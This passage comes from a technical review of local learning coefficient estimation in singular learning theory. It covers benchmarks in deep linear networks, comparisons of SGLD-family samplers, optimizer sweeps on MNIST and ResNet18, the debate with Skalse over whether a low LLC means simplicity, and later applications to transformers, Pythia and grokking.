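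For equal widths, the reference value is thus at least half the LLC. An error of that size is compatible with the claim that the estimates have the right order of magnitude, but it undermines any claim that they are accurate to within a few per cent. Where Aoyagi's value is below the LLC, an estimate that matches it is also too low, but looks correct when plotted against it.

### A case where only the estimate changes

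Furman and Lau also tracked the LLC estimate during training, in deep linear networks with five inputs and five outputs. The target multiplied the five inputs by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. When the initial weights are small, such a network learns the five input directions one after another, and the loss falls in steps. At regular intervals, Furman and Lau replaced the labels with the network's current outputs, so that the current parameters fit them perfectly, and ran SGLD for 100 steps. The estimated LLC rose as the training loss fell, and they concluded that it detects changes in the network's rank.

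The exact LLC probably did not change. Matrices that start with Gaussian weights almost certainly keep full rank during training, even when some of their singular values are tiny. If the hidden layers have at least five units, the product is then an invertible 5 × 5 matrix and the LLC is 25/2. The estimate rose because directions that the network has not yet learned have too little curvature for the sampler to detect. The estimate can still be a useful signal of learning, but in this experiment it tracked the number of directions with detectable curvature, not the volume exponent.

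### Exact values at two kinds of minima

Hitchcock and Hoogland replaced the lower bound with the LLC at the solution tested. They first posted their benchmark in July 2025 and later revised it. Feedback from Pepin Lehalleur on an earlier version led them to distinguish between what they call special and generic solutions.

The two studies share no authors but come from closely connected groups of researchers. Hitchcock did the work as a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne, where Lau and Murfet are also affiliated. Hoogland has written other papers with Furman, Wang, Murfet and Wei, and Furman and Lau thanked him for feedback on their 2024 paper. The benchmark is therefore not an independent replication, although it corrects a weakness in the earlier test.

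All layers in the benchmark have the same width H. For a special solution, every matrix starts as r ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, where r is at most H/2. The zero blocks line up, so the solution lies where many families of solutions meet. Its LLC equals the global coefficient, so Aoyagi's formula gives it exactly. For a generic solution, Hitchcock and Hoogland give each matrix its own random rank and shuffle its rows and columns. In both cases they then apply random changes of basis, which leave the LLC unchanged, and control their size so that the weights have a variance of roughly 1/H.

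To compute the LLC of a generic solution, they record the rank of every product of consecutive matrices. They then find the families of solutions that pass through that solution, compute the codimension of each family and halve the smallest. In the 2 × 2 example, a solution with W₂ = 0 and W₁ of rank 1 belongs both to the family where W₂ is zero and to the larger family where both matrices have determinant zero, so its LLC is 1.5 rather than 2.

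This rule extends Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's result from the global coefficient to individual solutions. They wrote in 2024 that they expected the extension to hold but left it to future work. Hitchcock and Hoogland state it as a theorem without including a proof. Because the number of families grows quickly with network size, the search becomes infeasible for large networks, so they tested generic solutions only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, with two to five matrices and widths of 5 to 50. The tests at special solutions cover four classes, from 100,000 to 100 million parameters.

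### Five samplers compared

The benchmark compares plain SGLD with four other samplers. RMSPropSGLD divides the step for each parameter by a running measure of that parameter's recent gradients, so it takes larger steps in flat directions. AdamSGLD also adapts to past gradients and adds a form of momentum. SGHMC adds momentum with friction, and SGNHT adjusts the friction as it runs. Hitchcock and Hoogland used 100 networks and varied the step size. They ran each chain for 50,000 steps with n = 1,000,000, γ = 1 and minibatches of 500, and discarded the first 90 per cent of the steps. They report most of the errors only in plots.

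At special solutions, every sampler had an average relative error near zero at some step size. For plain SGLD, however, a significant fraction of chains diverged at those step sizes. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. Their advantage was clear at 1 million and 10 million parameters, smaller at 100 million and uncertain at 100,000. In the larger classes, they also ranked pairs of networks correctly over a wider range of step sizes. An average error near zero is a weak criterion, though, because overestimates for some networks can cancel underestimates for others.

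The comparison between special and generic solutions used the small networks:

| Sampler | Special solutions | Generic solutions |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | too low, more scatter | accurate |
| RMSPropSGLD | slightly too high | consistently too high, less scatter |
| AdamSGLD | slightly too high | consistently too high, less scatter |
| SGHMC and SGNHT | accurate, more scatter | accurate, less scatter |

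Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates. They chose the step size that gave each sampler the best average accuracy, which requires knowing the true local learning coefficient. Nobody knows that value for an ordinary network, so these results are closer to a best case than to what a user should expect.

The low SGLD estimates at special solutions probably come from slow exploration. At such a solution, the zero blocks of all N matrices multiply together, so the loss along them grows like the 2N-th power of the distance from w∗. The chain starts with no slope in these directions and has to drift outwards on noise alone until the loss begins to rise. Larger steps would speed this up, but the steep directions limit the step size. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that increasing the step size improved accuracy little and made more chains fail. The multiplicity m also lowers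 the estimate, but its effect is too small to explain much. With at most five matrices, it lowers the estimate by about 0.5, while the LLC of a network of typical width in this class is in the hundreds.

The solutions in the 2024 test had independent random ranks, so they resembled the generic solutions, where plain SGLD did well in small networks. That supports the estimator, but it also means accurate estimates should often have been above Aoyagi's value. One can't tell from the published plots how often they were. Exact local values would settle the question, but for the larger networks, computing them with the current method takes too much computation.

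Hitchcock and Hoogland also estimated LLCs for individual attention heads in a four-layer language model. They had no exact values to check these estimates against, so they could only compare the samplers' stability. Unlike plain SGLD, RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves over training. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD failed visibly by returning invalid numbers, while SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates.

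## Optimizer comparisons and the paper's claims about degeneracy

In 2023, Lau and colleagues claimed that the degeneracy of a neural network is more than its number of flat directions, the directions in which the parameters can move without changing the loss. They illustrated this with the loss from their 500-run test

L = (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴

whose minima are the line w₁ = 1 and the isolated point (0, 0). A parameter on the line can move along it freely, and the loss rises quadratically in the other direction, so the LLC is 1/2. At the origin no direction is free. Counting flat directions would therefore treat it as an ordinary minimum in two dimensions, with an LLC of 1.

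But near the origin the loss grows only like the eighth power of the distance. The parameters with loss below ε fill a disc of radius about ε^(1/8) and area πε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4. Counting the zero eigenvalues of the Hessian gives too low a value instead. All second derivatives vanish at the origin, so both directions would count as flat and the LLC would be 0.

The free energy grows like ½ log n near the line and ¼ log n near the point at the origin, so with enough data the Bayesian posterior favours the point over the infinite line. Integrating exp(−nL) over the two regions gives the one around the origin about n^(1/4) times as much weight as the one around the line, or about ten times as much at n = 10,000.

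The deep linear network test adds little support for this claim. These networks are only mildly singular, so counting flat directions at a typical point of the largest family of solutions gives the right global coefficient. The estimator has to measure more than the number of flat directions at Hitchcock and Hoogland's special solutions, and the plain SGLD estimates there were too low.

### SGD and entropy-SGD on handwritten digits

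In their main neural network experiment in 2023, Lau and colleagues compared two optimizers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units and 1,863,690 parameters. They trained it 80 times with SGD and 80 times with entropy-SGD, always on the same data. They chose 200 passes through the data for each run to bring the training error below 0.01 per cent.

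Pratik Chaudhari and colleagues developed entropy-SGD to find wide valleys in the loss. At each step, it samples a few nearby parameter settings with Langevin dynamics and uses them to reduce a local free energy instead of the loss at a single point. Among solutions that fit the data equally well, those with a lower LLC have a lower free energy, so entropy-SGD should favour them.

As expected, the estimates were lower for entropy-SGD, and they varied little between runs. This is a useful sanity check, but it favours the estimator, because entropy-SGD and the estimator both depend on the losses of randomly sampled parameters near the current ones.

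The estimates for both optimizers were around 1,000, which Lau and colleagues contrasted with the network's 1.9 million weights. These values are not calibrated, because the estimate depended on γ and the length of the chain. With γ = 100, a step size of 10⁻⁵ and only 400 steps, a direction with curvature 0.05 would add about 0.18 to the estimate instead of the correct 0.5, and shallower directions would add even less. The experiment supports a ranking of the two optimizers at one sampler setting, but provides little evidence about the size of either LLC.

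### Training settings and ResNet18

The 2024 revision moved the MNIST experiment to an appendix and put a larger study in the main text. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They changed one setting at a time:

| Setting varied | Range | Held fixed | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005–0.2 | batch size 512, no momentum | 30,000 |
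| Batch size | 16–1,024 | learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 |
| Momentum | 0–0.9 | learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 |
| L2 penalty | 0–0.1 | learning rate 0.0005, batch size 512, momentum 0.9 | 15,000 |

The L2 penalty adds a multiple of the squared weights to the training loss. Lau and colleagues also repeated the first two sweeps with momentum and the last one without it. They ran every configuration with five random seeds.

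The training loss reached zero in most runs of the main sweeps, but the LLC estimates still differed between these runs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum went with lower estimates and higher test accuracy. Researchers often describe these settings as implicit regularization, because they seem to steer training towards simpler solutions without an explicit penalty. Stronger L2 penalties also went with lower estimates.

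Nobody knows the exact LLC of a ResNet18, so Lau and colleagues interpret only differences between networks in the same sweep. They tuned the sampler once per sweep and used the same settings for every network in it. They removed by hand any chains that diverged or gave negative estimates. They report that such cases were rare and only widened the error bars.

The pattern is consistent but has other possible explanations. One is that the estimates partly measure ordinary curvature. In the learning-rate sweep, the chains had 3,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁷, too few to reach their final spread in directions with curvature much below 0.4. In those directions the sampled parameters have a narrow Gaussian distribution whose width hardly depends on the loss, so their average excess loss is proportional to the curvature. Summed over many directions, this excess loss is a multiple of the trace of the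 Hessian. Lau and colleagues derive the same expression for an older family of flatness measures, which they consider unsuitable for singular models.

Lower estimates could also partly reflect more complete training. A higher learning rate or more momentum takes a network further through training in the same number of steps, and the cross-entropy loss, which these classifiers minimize, flattens as a network becomes more confident in its correct answers.

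In the L2 sweep, the sampler used the loss without the penalty, so the trained parameters were not at a minimum of that loss. A chain that starts at these parameters can drift to a lower loss, which reduces the estimate. A stronger penalty makes this drift larger.

Even without these complications, the sweeps would establish only a correlation. A change in learning rate could lower the LLC and separately improve test accuracy. Testing whether a low LLC causes better generalization would require changing the LLC while holding the other effects of training constant.

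### A small transformer and the rescaling test

The revision also includes a language model, a transformer with two attention layers and 3,355,016 parameters. Lau and colleagues trained it ten times on about five billion tokens (word fragments) from the Pile, a large text collection. They wanted only to check that the method gives consistent results on language data. The estimates were similar across runs and far below the number of parameters.

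These values are even harder to interpret than those for MNIST. The inverse temperature was 1/log 100, as if the dataset had 100 examples, and γ was 100. If the factor n in the estimator was also 100, the Gaussian pull would have hidden most directions with curvature much below 5.

The rescaling test of the small ReLU network is weaker evidence than it looks. If the hand-set step sizes offset the rescaling exactly, the new chain is the old one in different units, except for the Gaussian pull, so the estimate stays nearly constant by construction. Furman and Lau acknowledge that a practical method would have to learn these step sizes during sampling.

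### Does a low LLC mean a simple solution?

The 2024 revision presents the LLC as a way to reconcile the size of neural networks with the principle of parsimony, the idea that simpler models should predict better. It relies on Watanabe's result that the average error of Bayesian prediction exceeds the lowest error the model can achieve by about λ/n, where λ is the learning coefficient and n is the number of training examples. A large network can therefore generalize well if its λ is small. For a regular model with as many parameters as the MNIST network, the excess would be 15.5, far above the loss of 2.3 from guessing digits at random. With λ = 1,000, it would be 0.017.

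This explains how good generalization is possible, but not why neural networks find solutions that generalize on real data. Joar Skalse criticizes this gap in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), pointing out that a network can usually fit the correct training labels while giving random answers on the test set. Most functions that fit the training data generalize badly, so a theory of generalization must explain why training avoids them.

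Singular learning theory says that, given enough data, the posterior concentrates on solutions with a low learning coefficient. Skalse objects that such solutions need not be simple functions. Whether they are depends on how the model translates parameters into functions, and the general theorems say nothing specific about that. His example is a polynomial with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

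He argues that, given the single data point (1, 1), this model favors x⁴ over simpler functions that also fit, because x⁴ has a lower learning coefficient.

The example does not produce this ranking. Suppose the true function is the constant 1 or x⁴, and the inputs take enough different values to determine all five coefficients of the polynomial. Each coefficient then adds 1/2 to λ, whether its correct value is one or zero, so λ is 5/2 in both cases. The maximum multiplicity is 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, which slightly favours the constant. If the loss depends only on the single data point, λ is 1/2 at every solution, because adjusting θ₁ alone can correct any error.

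The objection survives the flaw. In the comments below the post, Murfet was unsure which function had the lower coefficient but agreed that one can build a model in which the simpler function has the higher LLC. Furman and Lau published such a model in February 2024, and the revision repeats it in an explicit response to Skalse. It has a single parameter w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

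Here f₁ is a simple function, such as the identity, and f₂ is a complicated one, such as a random lookup table. If f₂ is the true function, the best parameter is w = 0 and the loss grows like w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16. If f₁ is the true function, the best parameter is w = 1 and the loss grows like (1 − w)², so λ = 1/2. The preference for the lookup table is strong, since about 56 per cent of the values of w reproduce f₂ with a squared error less than 0.0001 times the squared difference between f₁ and f₂, while only 0.13 per cent come that close to f₁.

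Lau and colleagues conclude that the LLC measures complexity relative to a model, in the sense of how precisely one must set that model's parameters to obtain a given solution. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function, is meant to describe the function itself. The two can disagree, and Lau and colleagues accept Skalse's point that a preference for low LLCs cannot by itself explain why networks learn simple functions. They add that their example is contrived. They suggest that the weights of a real network behave more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions, so the two kinds of complexity may be related. They leave this to future work.

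The two sides ended up closer than the title of Skalse's post suggests. Skalse thinks low coefficients almost certainly go with simplicity in neural networks, but that this is an extra assumption that needs its own explanation. Murfet wrote that singular learning theory comes close to explaining how models with too many parameters can generalize, but is far from explaining why neural networks do so on natural data. He saw its main value in studying sudden changes during training, and Skalse agreed that it could be useful there.

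Two of Skalse's other criticisms also apply to the LLC. The theorems describe the limit of infinite data, while the puzzle concerns limited data. They also assume a kind of smoothness in the loss that ReLU networks lack. Skalse considers Bayesian sampling a good approximation of gradient descent. Lau and colleagues are more cautious and say that the link between the LLC and a network's inductive bias is rigorous only for Bayesian learning.

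The parsimony claim therefore holds in a limited sense. The LLC shows why parameter count is the wrong measure of complexity for a singular model, but it does not show that the solutions neural networks tend to reach are simple in the ordinary sense.

### Later applications

Later work has mostly used the LLC as Murfet proposed, to follow changes during training. Furman and Lau gave an early example with deep linear networks, but noted that the changes in rank were already visible from the training loss alone. The method is more useful if it finds changes that are hard to see in the loss.

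Jesse Hoogland and colleagues looked for such changes in small transformers in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025). They divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve levelled off. The stages matched changes in the language model's abilities, from predicting pairs of adjacent tokens to continuing patterns that had appeared earlier in the text. George Wang and colleagues (2025) then estimated a refined LLC for individual attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. The refined LLC varies only one part of the network and can use a chosen type of data. It helped them find a previously unknown group of cooperating heads, the multigram circuit. Hoogland discussed this circuit with Filan (2024) in *38.2*, an episode of the podcast AXRP.

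Researchers can check these findings by examining the network directly, so the findings do not depend on accurate estimates. But the curve can jump without a change in the exact LLC, as the tests on deep linear networks showed.

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested the estimates on much larger models. They used copies of the open Pythia language models saved throughout training, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each copy, they rounded the weights to evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. Copies with higher LLC estimates needed more values, and the relationship was close to linear over a large part of training (R² = 0.98).

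Urdshals and colleagues call this an independent check on LLC estimates for large models. The result is encouraging, but the check is less independent than that suggests, because both rounding and SGLD involve perturbing the weights and measuring how much the loss rises. All the points on each line also come from a single training run in which both quantities grow over time, and the fits exclude points outside the linear range.

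The theory does not predict the line either. Urdshals and colleagues derive that about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per parameter are needed for a small loss tolerance ε. At ε = 0.5 this is λ/d, or at most half a bit, which is not enough to distinguish even two values. Also, the formula implies that the logarithm of the number of values is proportional to λ, not the number itself. Urdshals and colleagues say their main limitations are that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and likely differ from the true values.

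In the Pythia models the LLC estimate rises during training, whereas in the ResNet18 sweeps lower estimates were associated with better test accuracy. These results are compatible because the free energy depends on both loss and complexity. A language model can reduce its loss by learning more structure, which raises the LLC. A lower LLC is an advantage only when comparing solutions with similar losses.

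Grokking offers such a comparison. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, begins to generalize. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, studied it in networks that learn to add numbers modulo a prime, with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. They describe grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a higher LLC to a generalizing one with a lower LLC. In their experiments, LLC estimates computed only from training data tracked the onset of generalization.

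They also derived exact formulas for the LLC, which are rare for nonlinear networks. At a typical solution of a network with K hidden units, where K is not too large, the LLC is K(3p − 1)/2. This is half the parameter count, 3pK, minus a half for each hidden unit, because each unit can be rescaled in one way without changing the network's output. With p = 97 and K = 100, the LLC is 14,500, compared with 14,550 for a regular model with as many parameters. So a nonlinear network can be almost regular at a typical solution. Special solutions that use fewer distinct hidden units have lower LLCs.

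According to Cullen and colleagues, the LLC ranks the competing solutions by posterior weight, but the optimizer determines when, or whether, the network moves from one to the other.
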